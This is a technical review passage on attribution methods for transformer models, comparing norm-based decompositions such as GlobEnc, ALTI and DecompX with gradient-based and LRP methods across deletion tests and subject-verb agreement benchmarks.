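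Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Layer normalization changed it more, by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2. GPT-2 normalizes before the network and BERT after it, so the two normalization figures are for different points in the block.

The BERT-base numbers match those from 2022, when Kobayashi and colleagues reported rank correlations of 0.79 across the feed-forward network, 0.96 across the residual connection after it, and 0.73 across the normalization that follows. They used the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as in their earlier studies and masked 12% of the tokens, as in BERT's training.

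A rank correlation gives every cell equal weight. In BERT, most of a vector's length comes from the token itself, so nearly all the other cells in a row are small. A change of 0.21 could therefore come largely from reordering tokens that contribute almost nothing. The change shows that the network alters the map, but gives little indication of how much of the vector's content the network affects.

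### Which token pairs gain

Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for the pairs of tokens whose connection the network strengthens most. In the 2022 version, they scaled each row of the maps to sum to 1, subtracted the map before the network from the map after it, and averaged the difference for each pair of words. They left out each token's contribution to itself and pairs that occurred only once.

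In layer 1 of BERT-base, the feed-forward network strengthened the contribution of "det" to "##our" (the two pieces of "detour") and of "phones" to "cell". In layer 6, it strengthened the contribution of "behalf" to "on" and of "tasked" to "with". By layer 10, many of the most strengthened pairs were repetitions of one word in the same text, such as two uses of "maison".

The 2022 paper's examples were three interesting pairs picked from the top ten in a layer. The later paper is more systematic. One of its authors labelled the top 50 pairs in each layer, and the most common kinds were pieces of a single word and parts of a phrase. How strongly two words tend to occur together explains little of the effect, since its correlation with how much the network amplified their connection was only 0.06 to 0.14.

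The pairs that the network weakens make this pattern less convincing. The full 2022 lists for layer 1 include "seven" to "months" and "red" to "sandstone", which are also parts of phrases. The network weakened the link from "f" to "##oy" in layer 1 and strengthened it in layer 2. Such pairs may appear at both ends of the ranking because neighboring words and word pieces already have large contributions after attention, so any change to them is large in absolute terms. To show that the network specifically strengthens phrases, an analysis would have to compare the strengthened pairs with weakened pairs of similar initial size. A second annotator would also help, since one person's labels can't be checked for consistency.

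Some of the weakening has a plausible purpose. In layer 3, the network reduced the contributions of month names to one another, as from "June" to "October". In layer 12, it reduced the contributions of ordinary words to the classification token. BERT uses that token's final vector to predict whether two passages belong together, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network removes information irrelevant to this task.

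### Cancellation and redundancy

The components around the feed-forward network undo part of its effect. In most layers, the residual connection adds back an input vector more than twice as long as the network's output, so the input's mix of tokens tends to outweigh the network's mix in the sum.

Based on the 2022 figures for BERT-base, the residual connection can have reversed at most about two thirds of the network's change to the map. The network changed the map by 0.21, and the residual connection changed it by 0.04. Rank correlations obey a form of the triangle inequality, so a small second change cannot fully reverse a large first one. With these values, the map after the residual connection must still differ from the map before the network by at least 0.07.

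Layer normalization can cancel more of the feed-forward network's effect through gamma. A few dimensions of the network's output have much larger values than the rest, and gamma tends to be small in these dimensions. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions with the lowest gamma (about eight in a model with 768), the contextualization change caused by the network fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

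Kobayashi and colleagues take the cancellation as a sign that the layer may do redundant work, with the feed-forward network changing the mix of tokens and the surrounding components changing it back. The results for the outlier dimensions also allow a simpler reading, that a few very large values dominate the measurement because Euclidean length squares every entry. In GPT-2, about eight dimensions produce almost all of the measured effect. In the other 760, the network barely changes the order of the contributions, so there is little to cancel.

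GPT-2 also has no normalization between the network's output and the end of the layer, so the output is added to the residual vector with its outlier dimensions intact. A later gamma can shrink these dimensions in the next component's input, but they remain in the residual vector.

Even if the feed-forward network's effect on the attention map were completely cancelled, the network would not be redundant. The map records only how much each token contributes. If the network uses "cell" and "phones" to compute that the text is about a device, the map still attributes the result to the same two words. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) confirms through experiments that the feed-forward network matters for performance when decoder-only models, the type GPT-2 belongs to, are trained from scratch. The redundancy that Kobayashi and colleagues propose could concern only the mixing of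 tokens. Testing it would require removing the network's effect on the mixing while keeping the rest of its output.

### A discrepancy in the residual formula

The paper's formula for the residual connection, in Appendix C.3, does not fit the rest of the method. The bypassed vector is a sum of token shares, so the residual connection should add each token's share of that vector to the same token's share of the output. As printed, the formula adds the whole vector to the share of the token whose output is being computed. Modarressi and colleagues add it token by token. The total is the same either way, so checking that the shares add up would not reveal the difference.

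If the experiments followed the printed formula, the maps after the residual connection would give too much weight to the token itself. In BERT, this would also affect the maps after layer normalization, and therefore the figure of 0.27. The formula does not affect the changes across the network itself (0.21 and 0.15), the amplified pairs, the comparison of vector lengths or the test with the lowest-gamma dimensions.

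Judging by the published numbers, the printed formula appears to be a misprint. Under that formula, the residual connection would change only the diagonal of the map, which is less than 1% of the cells for a text of about 120 tokens. To produce the reported change of 0.04, nearly all of these cells would have to move from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. That is implausible because a token's own share is usually already among the largest.

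### Cost and larger models

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their method becomes computationally demanding in models with billions of parameters. The closed form saves some computation because the integral no longer requires the gradient at many points. A larger source of computation remains, since the analysis sends one vector through the network for each pair of tokens, while an ordinary forward pass sends one per position.

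A text of 128 tokens in BERT-base requires about 50 million hidden values per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons per layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens would require about 7 billion values per layer, even though each token receives contributions only from itself and earlier tokens. Processing one position at a time saves memory but not computation.

Nobody appears to have published the full-layer analysis for a large language model. Liang and colleagues' version stops at the attention block, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone analyzed only attention. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts for large language models by keeping the tokens with the highest attribution scores. It computes those scores in smaller BERT-type models, using two successors of norm-based analysis. The scores therefore describe what the smaller model relies on, which may differ from what the large one uses.

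## From single layers to explanations of predictions, 2022 to 2026

An attention map shows how one layer builds its output vectors from its input vectors, but this is not enough to explain a prediction. After the first layer, the vector at each position mixes information from many words, so a contribution from position 5 is not the same as a contribution from the fifth word. The map also describes only vectors, while a prediction is a score for a class or a word. That score depends on only some directions of the vector. From 2022 on, several groups used the token shares of the 2021 analysis to address these problems.

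### Multiplying the maps: rollout and GlobEnc

The simplest way to connect layers is rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 together with the equal split between attention and the residual connection. It multiplies the attention maps $C^1, \dots, C^L$ of successive layers:

$$R = C^{L}\, C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

Suppose that in layer 1 the second word supplies 20% of position 1 and 50% of position 2. If position 1 then takes 90% from itself and 10% from position 2 in layer 2, the second word's total contribution to position 1 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 23%.

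*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplied norms across layers, whereas Abnar and Zuidema had multiplied attention weights. It also extended the 2021 analysis to include the layer's second residual connection and second normalization. It left out the feed-forward network because the network's activation is non-linear, so the network affects the scores only through the standard deviation used in the second normalization.

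They tested this on BERT-base, fine-tuned for classifying sentiment in movie reviews (SST-2), classifying inference between sentences (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). BERT's classifier reads only the final vector of the classification token, so they ranked the input tokens by their rolled-up contribution to that vector. They correlated this ranking with one from gradient × input, using the length of the product, which drops its sign.

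| Map used in rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | -0.11 | -0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights with the equal split | -0.24 | -0.05 | 0.13 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms with the residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms with the residual and first normalization | -0.21 | -0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The full 2021 scope, which includes the residual connection and the first normalization, fails on its own when its maps are multiplied across layers. Modarressi and colleagues conjecture that gamma is the reason. A few dimensions have extreme gamma values, and those with unusually high values in one normalization tend to have unusually low values in the other. An analysis that stops between the two would leave these dimensions distorted. The 2021 scope also did badly when they compared the maps of single layers, so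 multiplying the maps is not the only cause.

### A different measure: ALTI

The same 2021 shares work much better with another measure of size. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà kept them, along with rollout, in their method ALTI, which they introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. If $T_j$ is token j's share and y is the attention block's output, its score is

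$$\max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1\big)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The scores for each position are then scaled to sum to 1. Apart from biases, $y - T_j$ is what remains of the output without token j's share, so the score measures how much length the output loses when that share disappears.

For example, the three shares (5, 0), (-4, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (1, 2). Their Euclidean lengths are 45%, 36% and 18% of the sum of the lengths. ALTI gives all the credit to (0, 2), because removing either of the other two would make the output longer. This handles cancellation better than length does, but it doesn't credit any token for the 1 left in the first dimension.

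The authors tested the change with comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting up to half of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked. On SST-2 with BERT, rolled-up norms scored 0.134. Measuring each share's distance from the output instead, still with Euclidean length, raised the score to 0.300, and replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised it to 0.317. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference. So the offsetting normalizations seem to matter mainly when the measure is a share's own length.

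### Carrying the shares to the prediction: DecompX

Rollout reduces each word's contribution to a single number before the next layer, discarding the direction of the contribution vector. Suppose the vector at some position is the sum of (1, 0) from word A and (0, 1) from word B, and the next layer uses only the first dimension. Rollout assigns both words equal shares, although only A's contribution passes through that layer.

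DecompX, which the GlobEnc group published in 2023, avoids this by carrying the shares themselves. If $x_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector at position j that comes from word k, attention produces

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

The residual connections, normalizations and feed-forward networks then act on each word's share separately, and so does the final classifier. Each word ends up with one number per class, positive if the word supports the class and negative if it counts against it. For each class, the words' numbers add up to the class score. To make the sum exact, Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias vector among the words, giving more to words whose shares have a large dot product with it, whether positive or negative.

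DecompX multiplies each share of a hidden neuron's input by the slope g(S)/S, where g is the activation function and S is the neuron's total input. Integrated gradients does the same. For example, if a GELU neuron receives 3 from one word and -2 from another, its total input is 1 and its output is 0.84, so both methods assign 2.52 to the first word and -1.68 to the second.

In the ICLR paper, Kobayashi and colleagues contrast DecompX with their own method as "with vs. without approximation". This contrast does not hold for this step, where the two methods differ only in how they treat biases. Modarressi and colleagues also call their rule an approximation. They assume that the activation function never decreases, which is not true of GELU, but the shares add up exactly without that assumption.

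### How token shares relate to gradients

Norm-based and gradient-based methods are closer than the 2020 argument against plain gradients suggests. If the attention weights and the normalization's divisor stay fixed, and we leave biases aside, the attention block is linear:

$$y_i = \sum_j x_j M_{i,j}$$

The matrix $M_{i,j}$ combines every operation applied to $x_j$ on its way to position i. If those two quantities are frozen, it is also the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$, so token j's share, $x_j M_{i,j}$, is the gradient multiplied by the input. The same holds for DecompX across the whole network if the activation slopes g(S)/S are frozen too.

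In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the prediction score and passes it backward, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The standard version for transformers holds the same quantities fixed, and its rule for activations is equivalent to using the same slope. LRP and DecompX without its bias step should therefore give each word the same score, even though DecompX works forward. This is a prediction from the formulas, since Arras and colleagues did not include DecompX in their experiments.

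Freezing the attention weights ignores a token's effect on those weights. Suppose each token consists of two numbers, a key and a value, and a head weights the values by a softmax over the keys. If token A is (1, 4) and token B is (1, 0), both have weight 0.5 and the output is 2.

| Method | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Token share | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | -1 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | -0.5 |

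Token B adds nothing to the sum, so its share is zero. But without B, token A would have all the weight and the output would be 4. The full gradient captures this effect, because a larger key for B would reduce A's weight. Like token B, attention sinks have large weights and short vectors, so the shares miss this effect for some of the tokens for which norms were most informative in 2020.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends LRP to cover the effect. It splits the score of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, then traces the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. But its scores need not add up to the output, and in this example they add up to 1 instead of 2. Gradient × input scores add up correctly here, but generally do not.

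### Deletion tests against gradient methods

GlobEnc's experiments use gradient × input as the standard for evaluating attribution maps, while the DecompX paper, from mostly the same authors, treats it as a competing method. If DecompX is more faithful than gradients, close agreement with gradients is a doubtful goal, and GlobEnc's correlations mainly show which maps resemble gradients. Tests that delete or mask tokens and measure how the model's output changes do not use gradients as the standard.

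ALTI did well in such tests. With BERT, its comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.317, against 0.223 for the best gradient method, a version of integrated gradients. The same comparison gave 0.308 against 0.214 on longer movie reviews (IMDB) and 0.372 against 0.317 on subject-verb agreement. ALTI also led clearly on Yelp reviews, where integrated gradients scored 0.111, though Ferrando and colleagues give two different figures for ALTI, 0.255 and 0.221. GlobEnc scored below integrated gradients on every dataset except Yelp, where it was slightly ahead.

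Modarressi and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens, which BERT was trained with, and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop indicates a better ranking. They used the three GlobEnc datasets and QNLI, a question-answering task.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
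| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on all four datasets. ALTI beats integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain but does worse on the other two. Including the feed-forward network helps GlobEnc a little and DecompX more. Without it, DecompX's score falls from 0.627 to 0.494 on SST-2 but hardly changes on QNLI.

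Most of DecompX's lead depends on extending the decomposition through the classifier. Without that step, a word's score is the norm of its final share, which has no sign, and DecompX drops to about the level of integrated gradients. On SST-2 it falls below GlobEnc, so carrying the shares through the layers does not always beat rollout.

The gradient methods in the table also give unsigned scores, because each token's score is the length of its gradient vector. A word that counts strongly against the predicted class therefore ranks high, even though masking it raises that class's probability. The table shows that DecompX, which is signed, gives good explanations, but it does not show how much of its advantage over gradients would remain if integrated gradients kept their sign too.

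### Blanking a value vector: Value Zeroing

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) measure a token's contribution with Value Zeroing, which sets token j's value vector to zero while the layer computes position i, and takes the cosine distance between the new layer output and the original. The change passes through the feed-forward network and both normalizations, so the method needs no rule for splitting the activation. But it keeps the original attention weights, so, like token shares, it misses a token's effect on those weights, and zeroing token B's value in the example above does not change the output.

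One comparison of these methods used sentences with grammatical agreement, where BERT had to choose between, say, "do" and "does" after "The pictures of Martha". Input tokens were blanked out one at a time, and the drop in the probability of the correct word was correlated with each method's scores, using rollout for the layer-by-layer methods. In fine-tuned BERT, the correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.21 for DeepLift (a relative of gradient × input), 0.19 for ALTI, 0.14 for attention norms, -0.09 for GlobEnc and -0.17 for the 2021 scope. The 2021 scope therefore also does poorly when the benchmark is not based on gradients, but here adding the second layer normalization, as GlobEnc does, did not fix the problem.

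Even the best of these correlations is low, and Modarressi and colleagues object to the test itself because it can make important words look unimportant. For example, in a review that calls a film "great and amusing", removing either word alone may change little. They also found that Value Zeroing performed poorly on SST-2 and MNLI with RoBERTa, though they say different set-ups may have contributed.

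Mohebbi and colleagues argue that gradients are unreliable for analyzing single layers. A classifier trained on the masked position's vector found more information about grammatical number in later layers, while gradient × input gave lower and lower scores to the word that determines the number. The correlation between the two was -0.96, compared with 0.65 for Value Zeroing. The falling scores may still be correct, because once the number information has moved to the masked position, the prediction no longer depends much on the determining word's own position, and the gradient there should fall.

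Layer-by-layer gradients are also slow, because a map for every layer needs the derivative of every output vector with respect to every input vector. Modarressi and colleagues needed about 2 hours to compute these gradient maps for 256 SST-2 examples, but 5 seconds for all their weight-based and norm-based maps together. Explaining one prediction with gradient × input takes only a forward and a backward pass, so the speed advantage of norm-based methods applies to maps of the model's interior.

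### Subject-verb agreement in newer models

Subject-verb agreement can test attribution methods against a fairly clear answer, because the form of the verb should depend on its subject. Poerner and colleagues used this test in 2018. Arras and colleagues built a new benchmark from about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb.

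They included ALTI-Logit, a 2023 successor to ALTI. It splits the predicted word's score into contributions from each attention and feed-forward block, and traces only the attention part back to the input words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
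| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Plain gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The best method depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3. On BERT-base, AttnLRP ties with the plain gradient, which is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the architectures share most of their components.

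The most informative comparison is between LRP and gradient × input, because LRP is gradient × input with parts of the network frozen. On GPT-2 small, freezing those parts raises the hit rate from chance level to 73.8%. Including the raw dependence on attention weights, which token shares leave out, is therefore not worthwhile. AttnLRP includes it in a controlled form, which improves results on BERT and Llama but worsens them on GPT-2.

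The benchmark is based on the assumption that a model which picks the right verb relies on the subject, which is identified by an automatic parser. Errors in the reference answers can easily outweigh the differences between methods. An earlier version of the test, from the developers of ALTI-Logit, marked the first subject in the sentence as correct even when it belonged to another verb. After this was corrected, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the subject always ranks first.

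### Benchmarks in 2026

Recent work on larger models has found further problems with the tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that two metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, can compare methods unfairly when the methods' scores have different averages. It proposes a correction that makes every method retain the same amount of the input. The corrected comparison shows differences that a single ranking would hide, since some methods find a small set of sufficient tokens, some find a broad set of relevant ones, and others spread their scores over nearly the whole input.

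*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its new method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient methods, rollout and DePass, a decomposition-based method from 2025. The tasks are factual recall, reading comprehension and movie reviews. The combined masking score of a single method, integrated gradients, ranged from 11.1 on movie reviews to 61.6 on reading comprehension, so results from different tasks are hard to compare.

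*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to analyze why large language models fail on realistic benchmarks, citing the method's better faithfulness. Like the agreement test, it explains the difference between two tokens' scores, and it traces that difference back through every layer to the input.
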